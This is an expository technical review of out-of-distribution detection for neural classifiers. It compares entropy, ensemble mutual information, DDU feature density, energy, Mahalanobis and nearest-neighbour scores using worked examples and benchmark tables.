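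A fair comparison would apply the same scores to many real and synthetic cases. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides something similar for outlier detection, the related task of finding unusual rows without a classifier. It contains 790 datasets with real anomalies, 856 with statistical outliers and 800 that are synthetic.

Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchored ensemble did well on corrupted values because its networks were more varied. Their plots of toy data are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test the effect of diversity separately on the hospital data. Bayes by Backprop also did well on corrupted values, though they suspect it was uncertain because it had failed to fit the data.

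The training method could also explain part of the difference, since the breast cancer experiment used adversarial training. But adversarially trained networks would still become certain in their predictions for a record with a large enough typing error. For groups that overlap with the training patients, a different training method can't add information missing from the records.

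## Does high entropy mean unfamiliar, or only ambiguous?

High entropy can mean that an input is unfamiliar or only that it is ambiguous. A familiar but ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one can have the same predictive entropy, in which case no threshold can tell them apart. Mutual information, which measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree, can tell them apart when each member is certain about the unfamiliar input but their predictions differ. It misses the unfamiliar input when every member is unsure, and in tests on ImageNet photographs it did worse than the entropy of a single network. Researchers also disagree about whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty properly, and it tends to shrink as networks get wider.

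### Four inputs to a digit classifier

Suppose five networks classify digits and, for simplicity, divide all the probability between 4 and 9. The scores are in nats.

| Input | Members' probabilities for 4 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 0.99 five times | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Digit halfway between 4 and 9 | 0.5 five times | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
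| Shoe, networks disagree | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Shoe, every network unsure | 0.5 five times | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

An entropy threshold of 0.3 flags the shoe in both cases, but it also flags the ambiguous digit. The same threshold on mutual information accepts the ambiguous digit and flags the shoe only if the networks' predictions for it differ. If every network gives an uncertain prediction for the shoe, those predictions are identical to the ones for the ambiguous digit, so no score computed from them can separate the two.

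Ambiguous inputs do more harm when they are more common. If 2% of familiar digits are ambiguous, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar digits is still set by the clear ones, and the ambiguous digits only cause some of the false alarms. If 10% are ambiguous, with entropies spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.7, accepting 95% of familiar digits means accepting half of the ambiguous ones. The threshold has to rise to 0.55, and a shoe with an entropy of 0.5 is accepted as familiar.

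### Blending one digit into another

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared entropy with mutual information on images halfway between two MNIST digits. They first blended the digits by averaging their pixels, which gives something like two digits printed on top of each other, unlike the training data. They also used an autoencoder to compress each digit into a short list of numbers, averaged the two lists, and decoded the result. This usually gives a plausible pen stroke that could be either digit. They left dropout on in the network to get the varying predictions that mutual information requires.

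Entropy was high both when two digits were blended through the autoencoder and when their pixels were blended directly. Mutual information stayed roughly constant throughout the autoencoder blend but had a clear peak in the middle of the pixel blend. The same difference appeared across 3,000 halfway images.

Mutual information also failed to flag some unfamiliar inputs. Smith and Gal decoded images from every part of a two-dimensional version of the autoencoder's space and found nonsense images that the network classified with confidence, including a scrawl that it labelled a 2. In other areas far from the training data, entropy was high but mutual information was low. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights corrected some of these failures, though Smith and Gal judged this only from plots.

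They also show that a simpler measure, the variance of the members' probabilities, approximates mutual information. Replacing ln p with p − 1, the first term of its series around 1, gives

$$I \;\approx\; \sum_k \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2 - \bar p_k^{\,2}\right] = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m\big(p_k^{(m)}\big)$$

For the shoe the networks disagree on, the variance is 0.46 and the mutual information is 0.62. The approximation is rough, but it is consistent with Abe and colleagues getting similar results with the two measures.

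In their main test, Smith and Gal retrained the last part of an ImageNet network to distinguish cats from dogs, altered test photographs with three adversarial attacks, and measured how well each score separated the altered photographs from ordinary and noisy ones. The table gives the AUROC for the weaker version of each attack.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
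|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method (one step) | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Basic iterative method (many steps) | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Entropy did worse than guessing because the attacks push the network towards a confident wrong answer, while its predictions for many ordinary photographs were uncertain. Only mutual information was useful of the two scores, and only modestly. Flagging unusually low entropy would have given an AUROC of 0.93 against the basic iterative method, but that rule would accept an image of a shoe if its entropy was high. These results come from deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

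### Why one network's entropy isn't enough

A single network returns one set of probabilities and no estimate of how uncertain those probabilities are. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* assigns such a network zero epistemic uncertainty because the model "pretends to have precise knowledge" of the distribution.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats the epistemic uncertainty of a weighted collection of models as lower when the weight is more concentrated on a few similar models.

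Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single network can rank inputs the wrong way round. Let x₁ be an unfamiliar input and x₂ an ambiguous familiar one. Suppose the ensemble's mutual information is higher for x₁ by more than δ, while its predictive entropies for the two inputs differ by at most ε. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the members' average entropy, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}(x_1)\big) \;<\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}(x_2)\big) - (\delta - \epsilon)$$

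If δ is at least ε, the members' average entropy is lower for the unfamiliar input, so at least one member must give that input lower entropy than it gives the ambiguous one. In the example with the shoe that the networks disagree on, all five do, with 0.06 nats for the shoe and 0.69 for the ambiguous digit. An engineer who deploys only one network can't know in advance which input will get the higher entropy.

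The paper's informal summary omits the condition that the two predictive entropies are similar, but this condition matters. Suppose that for an unfamiliar input, one network gives class A a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, while both give it 0.99 for a clear familiar input. Mutual information is higher for the unfamiliar input, but so is each network's own entropy. The proof therefore concerns confusion between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, and a single network may still separate unfamiliar inputs from clear ones.

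This also explains why entropy often beats mutual information on standard benchmarks. If nearly all the familiar images are clear, high entropy usually means that an image is unfamiliar, whether or not the networks disagree.

### Training on ambiguous digits

To show the problem, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits. They made the ambiguous ones by blending digits through an autoencoder, and drew several labels for each from an ensemble's predictions. They also used the ensemble's mutual information to remove nonsense images. This gives a clean test, but it means the ambiguous digits are ones for which networks tend to make similar predictions, which may not be true of ambiguous inputs elsewhere.

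They trained three networks on this mixture and used Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the AUROC of each network's entropy and of a density score computed from that network's features.

| Network | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 (deeper convolutional network) | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

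Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, scored by confidence, had an AUROC of 0.972 against the same clothing images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but one would expect a drop to about 0.84 when half of the familiar digits are ambiguous.

### Adding a density score

The density score comes from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which uses one network but computes two scores. The network's residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps keep different inputs apart. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Both are meant to prevent feature collapse.

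After ordinary training, DDU fits a Gaussian to the features z of each class's training examples, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The density of a new input's features is the weighted sum

$$q(z) = \sum_{c} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c. A low density indicates an unfamiliar input. If the density is high, the softmax entropy then shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training data and needs no unfamiliar examples.

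When Mukhoti and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the density of the test digits rose while their entropy stayed about the same, which is how the two scores should respond to extra data.

The next table gives AUROCs on ordinary benchmarks, where few images are deliberately ambiguous. The ensembles had five networks, or three for ImageNet.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Entropy, one network | DDU density | Entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble |
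|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |

DDU beat a single network's entropy in every row and roughly matched the ensembles on CIFAR-10. But part of the improvement came from changing the network. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, entropy alone reached 0.854 with spectral normalisation, so the density added only about 0.02. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, spectral normalisation didn't help entropy, so the whole gain came from the density.

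Density also depends on good features. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, density had an AUROC of 0.543 on ImageNet-O, lower than the 0.587 for the entropy of an ensemble of three VGG-16 networks.

Mukhoti and colleagues found the largest effect of ambiguity in active learning, where a program repeatedly chooses the most uncertain unlabelled examples for a person to label. When choosing from ordinary MNIST digits, reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labels with a single network's entropy, 185 with the ensemble's entropy, 160 with DDU's density and 155 with the ensemble's mutual information. They then included 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Selection by a single network's entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%, because it kept choosing digits whose labels were of little use for training. DDU reached 70% with 240 labels, and its lead over the ensemble's entropy grew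 as the training set grew.

### Mutual information on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis's poor results for mutual information came from five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on nine sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, for four of those sets and the mean over all nine.

| Unfamiliar data | Entropy, one network | Average entropy of the members | Entropy, ensemble | Mutual information |
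|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 82.3 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| Caltech-45 (objects) | 64.0 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 79.4 |
| Openimage-O (varied photographs) | 70.8 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.2 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Mean of nine sets | 62.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

The "30–40% worse" in the abstract is in percentage points. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 rose from 59.2% to 90.1%, an increase of about 31 points, or 52% in relative terms. The average increase was about 17 points.

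They explain the failure by the relation between disagreement and average entropy. Networks can disagree strongly only if each is fairly certain of a different answer. Since the ensemble's entropy is at most ln K, the mutual information can't exceed ln K minus the members' average entropy. With 200 classes, ln K is 5.30 nats, so if the members' average entropy is 4.5, the mutual information is at most 0.8. An unfamiliar photograph that leaves every network unsure can therefore have as little mutual information as a clear familiar one, like the shoe in the first table. (Their text says that average entropy is much lower on unfamiliar images, but the argument only works if it is higher.)

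ImageNet-O was the exception. Mutual information was the best entropy-based score there, and it also beat the ensemble's entropy in Mukhoti and colleagues' test on the same images. Networks tend to be confidently wrong about these images, so they can disagree more.

Outlier exposure should have the opposite effect, because if all the networks give uniform predictions on unfamiliar inputs, entropy is at its maximum but their predictions don't differ. In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) gave this as a reason to doubt that disagreement is a generally useful signal of unfamiliarity.

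Xia and Bouganis view an ensemble as an average of several detectors, and they use Jensen's inequality to support this view. They rescale each network's entropy into a probability that the input is unfamiliar. The log loss of the averaged probability is then no higher than the networks' average log loss. The table also supports their view, because the members' average entropy beat a single network's entropy in every row, even though average entropy doesn't measure disagreement between the members' predictions.

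The inequality is a weak guarantee because it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one, and applies to log loss rather than FPR95. How much averaging helps depends on whether the networks make different mistakes, which only an experiment can show.

### What differs between the tests

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On ordinary benchmarks, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the ensemble's entropy beat its mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, in four of the five CIFAR comparisons. This is consistent with Xia and Bouganis's conclusion that disagreement isn't the better score there. Mutual information did best when the available familiar digits were mostly ambiguous, or when the unfamiliar images were selected to fool confident networks. On ordinary photographs of new things, each network's prediction tends to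 be uncertain, which entropy already captures.

The number of classes may also contribute. The mutual information of five networks, which measures their disagreement, can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however many classes there are. With 200 classes, average entropy can therefore vary over a much wider range than disagreement can. Xia and Bouganis found that average entropy did vary far more, and that it largely determined the ensemble's entropy.

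These studies differed in dataset, number of classes, network size and type of unfamiliar input, so it is unclear how much each one matters. One could find out by adding ambiguous photographs to the 200 ImageNet classes in controlled amounts and recording when mutual information starts to detect unfamiliar inputs better than entropy does.

Recent work suggests that entropy has confounders other than ambiguity. In 2026, Wu and colleagues found that a pretrained tabular model was less confident about new people making known gestures than about gestures missing from its context. Those known gestures needn't be ambiguous, and collecting data from more people could reduce the uncertainty, so it is at least partly epistemic. Even a method that perfectly separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would therefore wrongly flag known gestures from new people. This fits Li and colleagues' 2025 objection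 to equating uncertainty with unfamiliarity.

### Does the decomposition measure the right things?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) identify what they call incoherencies in using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty and the ensemble members' average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. They also question whether the two should add up to total uncertainty.

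Simple cases show why one might object. Suppose there are two classes and the training data leave several probabilities for class A equally plausible.

| Plausible probabilities for class A | Mutual information (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 or 0.21 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

Someone who thinks the probability could be anything from 0 to 1 seems to know less than someone who has narrowed it down to either 0 or 1, yet the mutual information is less than a third as high. Two models whose probabilities differ by 0.2 also have three times as much mutual information when those probabilities are near 0 as when they are around 0.5. Using the variance instead fixes the second problem but not the first.

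Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a measure of how much can be learned from new data. A single label is enough to determine a probability that must be 0 or 1, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about a probability that could take any value in between. On this view the values in the table are correct, because mutual information is the expected information from one label, and active learning acquires labels. The defence is less convincing for detection, where the engineer wants to know whether the input is unfamiliar, regardless of how much could be learned from its label.

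A more serious problem is that the members' average entropy can include epistemic uncertainty. When every network's prediction for the shoe is uncertain, the decomposition counts all 0.69 nats as aleatoric, as if the shoe were inherently ambiguous. But training on labelled shoes would remove that uncertainty, so by the usual definition it is epistemic. Mukhoti and colleagues accept this limit and say that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs. The two parts still add up to the total entropy, but their labels can be wrong for the out-of-distribution inputs that a detector is supposed to catch.

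*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) derives measures of uncertainty from the loss function. Log loss gives entropy and mutual information, while the Brier score gives the variance. Credal methods treat the plausible predictions as a set without weights, so one could measure epistemic uncertainty by the distance between the most extreme predictions. However, any measure based on how far the predictions differ is zero when all five networks give the shoe the same probabilities. DDU avoids this problem because it uses the features as well as the predictions.

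### Disagreement shrinks in larger models

Mutual information also depends on what counts as one model. Kirsch considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member averages M independently trained networks, the variance of its prediction is 1/M of a single network's, so with ten networks per member it falls by 90%. As M grows, the members all converge on the same prediction, and the mutual information goes to zero. He calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

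Grouping the networks only moves disagreement from between the groups to within them. The total mutual information of all the networks is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the average disagreement within them, and this total doesn't change. The predictive entropy of the whole collection also stays the same, because the average prediction over all the networks doesn't depend on how they are grouped.

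Kirsch checked this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of equal size, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. On SVHN images, the mutual information between groups fell as the groups got larger, and the AUROC slowly got worse. He considers the drop in AUROC modest but large enough to cancel the advantage over simple baselines such as entropy.

He suggests that something similar happens inside one large network. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may average away their differences much as an ensemble does. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST with layers of different widths. Wider networks had lower mutual information on both digits and clothing, but their accuracy stayed about the same and the AUROC against clothing improved slightly. Fellaji and Pennerath, whose earlier experiments he set out to reproduce, found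 that AUROC deteriorated significantly for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not for those trained on MNIST. Lower disagreement can therefore harm detection, but doesn't always.

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract one. Kirsch took a single wide MNIST network and learned ten masks, each keeping only some of the rows and columns of every weight matrix. He trained the masks to differ as much as possible while keeping the loss on the training digits low. The ten sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy.

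Kirsch also extracted ensembles from pretrained ImageNet networks, without training any masks. These networks normally average their features over the whole image before classifying it. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each region, up to 49 per image in the residual networks. On new photographs of the familiar classes, rejecting predictions based on disagreement between regions gave better accuracy and log loss than rejecting them based on the original network's entropy, but worse calibration. After temperature scaling, most of the advantage was on images with low uncertainty. He describes the results as mixed and says they don't prove that averaging inside the network causes the collapse.

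## How does entropy compare with other signals of unfamiliarity?

Entropy uses only a network's class probabilities, while other scores also use its logits, its features or a separate model of the inputs. Some of these other scores are clearly better than the probabilities at detecting photographs very different from the training classes. Even the best scores miss many out-of-distribution photographs that are close to those classes, and the ranking of the scores depends on the network. Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores, including entropy, measures the probability that an input is out-of-distribution.

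### What softmax discards

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between logits, and so do entropy and confidence. If a digit produces large logits and a letter produces small ones with the same gaps, entropy can't distinguish them.

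The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020):

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Adding c to every logit lowers the energy by c. As *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains, the energy should be lower for inputs like the training data and higher for other inputs. The table compares two inputs whose logits differ by a constant of 5.

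| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.585, 5, 5 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.112 | −9.61 |
| 4.585, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.112 | −4.61 |

An energy threshold of −7 accepts the first input and flags the second, while every entropy threshold treats them alike. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how energy relates to confidence:

$$E(x) = \ln\big(\max_k p_k\big) - \max_k z_k$$

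When the network is confident, the first term is close to zero and the energy is almost exactly minus the largest logit.

A weakness of the energy score is that it depends on the overall level of the logits, which training doesn't directly control. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so a network could shift all of an input's logits by any constant without changing its loss. If unfamiliar inputs have higher energy, this is a side effect of something else, such as their weaker features. The side effect is strong in some networks and nearly absent in others. On the easier OOD sets for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.5% for energy with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports an AUROC of 52.6% for energy with another network on the same sets, barely better than guessing, although using that network's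 confidence as the score gave 82.3%.

Energy can also fail on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network's logits eventually change linearly along a ray away from the data. If the largest logit rises, the energy falls without limit, so the input looks more and more familiar.

It is also possible to get more out of the probabilities themselves. GEN, a generalised form of entropy, replaces each class's contribution of −p ln p with

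$$p^{\gamma} (1 - p)^{\gamma}$$

for a small γ, and adds up the contributions of the most probable classes. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 0.40, compared with 0.0009 in ordinary entropy, so GEN responds much more to small probabilities on many classes. On the network where energy failed, GEN had an AUROC of 90.0% on the easier sets and 83.0% on the harder ones, compared with 82.3% and 78.3% for confidence.

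### Distance in feature space

A feature-based score compares the input's features with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. It then takes the distance from the input's features h to the nearest class mean:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance along the first feature and 25 along the second.

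A feature-distance score can detect inputs that entropy misses. If an input's features lie far from a class's cluster, on the side away from the decision boundary, the entropy is near zero but the distance is large. This is how a feature distance could separate the two hospital datasets almost perfectly when confidence failed to separate them.

However, distance can't separate inputs whose features overlap. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

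The Mahalanobis score can also fail because the features aren't Gaussian. Müller and Hein (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025) tested it on NINCO, a set of about 5,900 hand-checked photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. One network with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while a more accurate one, at 87.1%, had an FPR95 of 58.2%. The second network's feature vectors varied in length far more than the fitted Gaussians allow. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not, so a plain black image could pass as familiar. Short feature vectors tend to raise entropy, which can cause the opposite error of making familiar inputs look unfamiliar.

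Müller and Hein fix this by rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. The best of them, a large pretrained convolutional network (ConvNeXtV2-L), had an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption by using the distance from the input's features to the k-th closest training example. But like the Mahalanobis score, it weights the feature directions without any information about which ones matter. Li and colleagues measured how much this limits detection by using the OOD images themselves to choose the most useful directions. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer couldn't have chosen them in advance.

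### Modelling the inputs themselves

A generative model can estimate the probability density p(x) of inputs without labels, and a detector can then flag inputs of low density. This method often fails on images, although low density seems close to the definition of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues cite several papers in which generative models assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In their own test, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting photographs of textures as unfamiliar. It removed noise from these photographs accurately although it had never trained on them, which suggests that it had learned local patterns common to most images.

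High density also doesn't mean that an input is typical. In a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, almost all samples lie about √784 = 28 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about e³⁹² times the density at a typical sample, yet practically no samples fall near the centre. A detector that thresholds density would accept an input at the centre and rate it the most familiar of all.

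Even a perfect density model may not be the best detector. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A density score flags numbers far from zero in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high numbers gives 0.921. The density score flags −3, for example, which is about 3,000 times more probable under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one.

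Density models of a classifier's features, such as the one Mukhoti and colleagues use, avoid some of the problems of modelling pixels. But with these models too, a better fit can come with worse detection. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance of ImageNet features with a much cruder one, the fit got worse and detection steadily improved.

### Rankings on large benchmarks

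Zhang and colleagues divide their OOD datasets into "near" sets, which are hard to distinguish from the training classes, and "far" sets, which are easier. For ImageNet, the near sets contain photographs of other object classes, and the far sets contain plants, textures and varied web photographs. The table gives AUROCs in percent for some of their methods.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
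|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Relative Mahalanobis takes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. ASH removes or rescales some of the network's activations and then computes the energy. ASH did best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10, and no score led on every dataset. ASH beat confidence by 10.5 points on the far ImageNet sets but by only 2.2 on the near sets.

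These scores are affected by changes in style as well as by new classes. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, noisy and artistic versions of the familiar ImageNet classes to the in-distribution test images, the AUROC of the confidence score fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near-OOD sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far-OOD sets.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. The combination of network and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of network or score alone. Detection tended to worsen as accuracy fell below standard, most steeply for scores based on confidence, and most networks in this range were adversarially trained. Above standard accuracy, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose. Some modern training recipes, such as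 blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the largest logit and make its values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

They also measured how well each score separated OOD images from familiar images that the network had classified correctly, and from those it had misclassified:

| Score | OOD against correctly classified | OOD against misclassified | Misclassified against correctly classified |
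|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

Confidence responds strongly to difficult familiar images, which makes it a worse OOD detector but helps an engineer who also wants to catch ordinary mistakes. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features in many layers with those of the training data, is no better than guessing at catching those mistakes. It had the second-best average rank in this study, but in Zhang and colleagues' older benchmark its AUROC on ImageNet was only 61.7% on the near sets and 79.7% on the far sets. This study also included handwritten digits, clothing and synthetic images, which may explain part of the difference.

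Neither of these comparisons includes plain entropy or deep ensembles. Confidence is a reasonable substitute for entropy, although GEN's results suggest that the small probabilities carry extra information when there are a thousand classes. The closest evidence on ensembles is Xia and Bouganis's test on 200 ImageNet classes, where averaging five networks lowered entropy's mean FPR95 by about 4 percentage points.

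### Current pretrained networks and the hardest images

Networks pretrained on very large image collections detect unfamiliar images better. Zhang and colleagues found that in every detection test, DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, beat a network of the same size trained only on ImageNet. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis scores on features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, improve as the network gets larger.

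*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that shows how much remains undetected. Its OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, starting with 2,597 that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the thousand classes. Annotators identified the object in each image using reverse image search, AI-generated descriptions and comparisons with similar classes. They kept the 655 images whose objects clearly belong to a class outside the thousand. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

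Among eight classifiers tested with 21 scores each, the best combination was DINOv3 with seven billion weights and a relative Mahalanobis score on rescaled features, which still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. For ResNet-50, the best score had an FPR95 of 80.2%. Scores from the Mahalanobis family did best on six of the eight networks, but their lead over the next-best score was small (2.1 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for DINOv3). EVA02-L, another large pretrained network, had a lowest FPR95 that was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

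These images are an extreme case because they went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. ImageNet's training images probably include similar mistakes, in which case the networks have learned to classify such fish as electric rays. Under the definition based on distributions, these images could even count as in-distribution images with wrong labels. The benchmark therefore measures whether a detector can recognize the limits of each class, which is harder than noticing an unusual image.

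### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues think that better scores can't fix the underlying problem. To see why, let π be the share of OOD inputs among all inputs, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of the two distributions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \cdot \frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}$$

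A classifier learns the probability of each label given x, but this formula doesn't use that probability. Entropy measures uncertainty about which known label applies, while feature distance measures how unusual the input looks to a network trained to separate known labels. A generative model estimates p_in, but the training data doesn't determine p_out.

The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's predictions are rightly uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from new classes, scores based on the logits had an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks also often make confident predictions on images from new classes. Across 14 classifiers and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for entropy. The problem also occurs with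 text. Entropy had an FPR95 of 95.7% for a language model trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, when the sentences came from image captions instead of the model's usual mix of sources.

They also estimated how well any score based on the features could do, by training a linear classifier to tell familiar examples from OOD ones. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on new ImageNet-like classes. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features. The existing scores did worse than the linear classifier.

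One objection to ensembles is that epistemic uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse with more training data. The objection is convincing for a last layer on fixed features, because enough data determine its weights. It is less convincing for whole networks, which can agree everywhere on the training distribution and still differ outside it. Kirsch found that disagreement shrinks in larger networks, which is a separate reason for concern.

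The strongest argument for the existing scores is that no detector can compute the odds above without assumptions about p_out. A detector only has to rank the inputs it will receive well enough to be useful, and Pearce and colleagues explain why ordinary training often makes entropy do this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores sometimes work reasonably well. The most direct alternative, an extra class for "anything else", also depends on assumptions. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues' argument rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't settle how well a score works on a particular, known kind of shift.

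### What each score costs

The table gives the costs on top of one trained classifier.

| Score | Preparation | Computation per input | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, confidence or energy | None | Almost none | None |
| Mahalanobis | One pass through the training data | Distances to K class means | Means and one covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | One pass through the training data | Search among stored examples | Features of all stored examples |
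| Generative model | Training a second model | At least one pass through it | The second model |
| Ensemble of M networks | M − 1 more training runs | M − 1 more passes | M − 1 more networks |

An ensemble's members can run in parallel on separate machines, which saves time but not computation.

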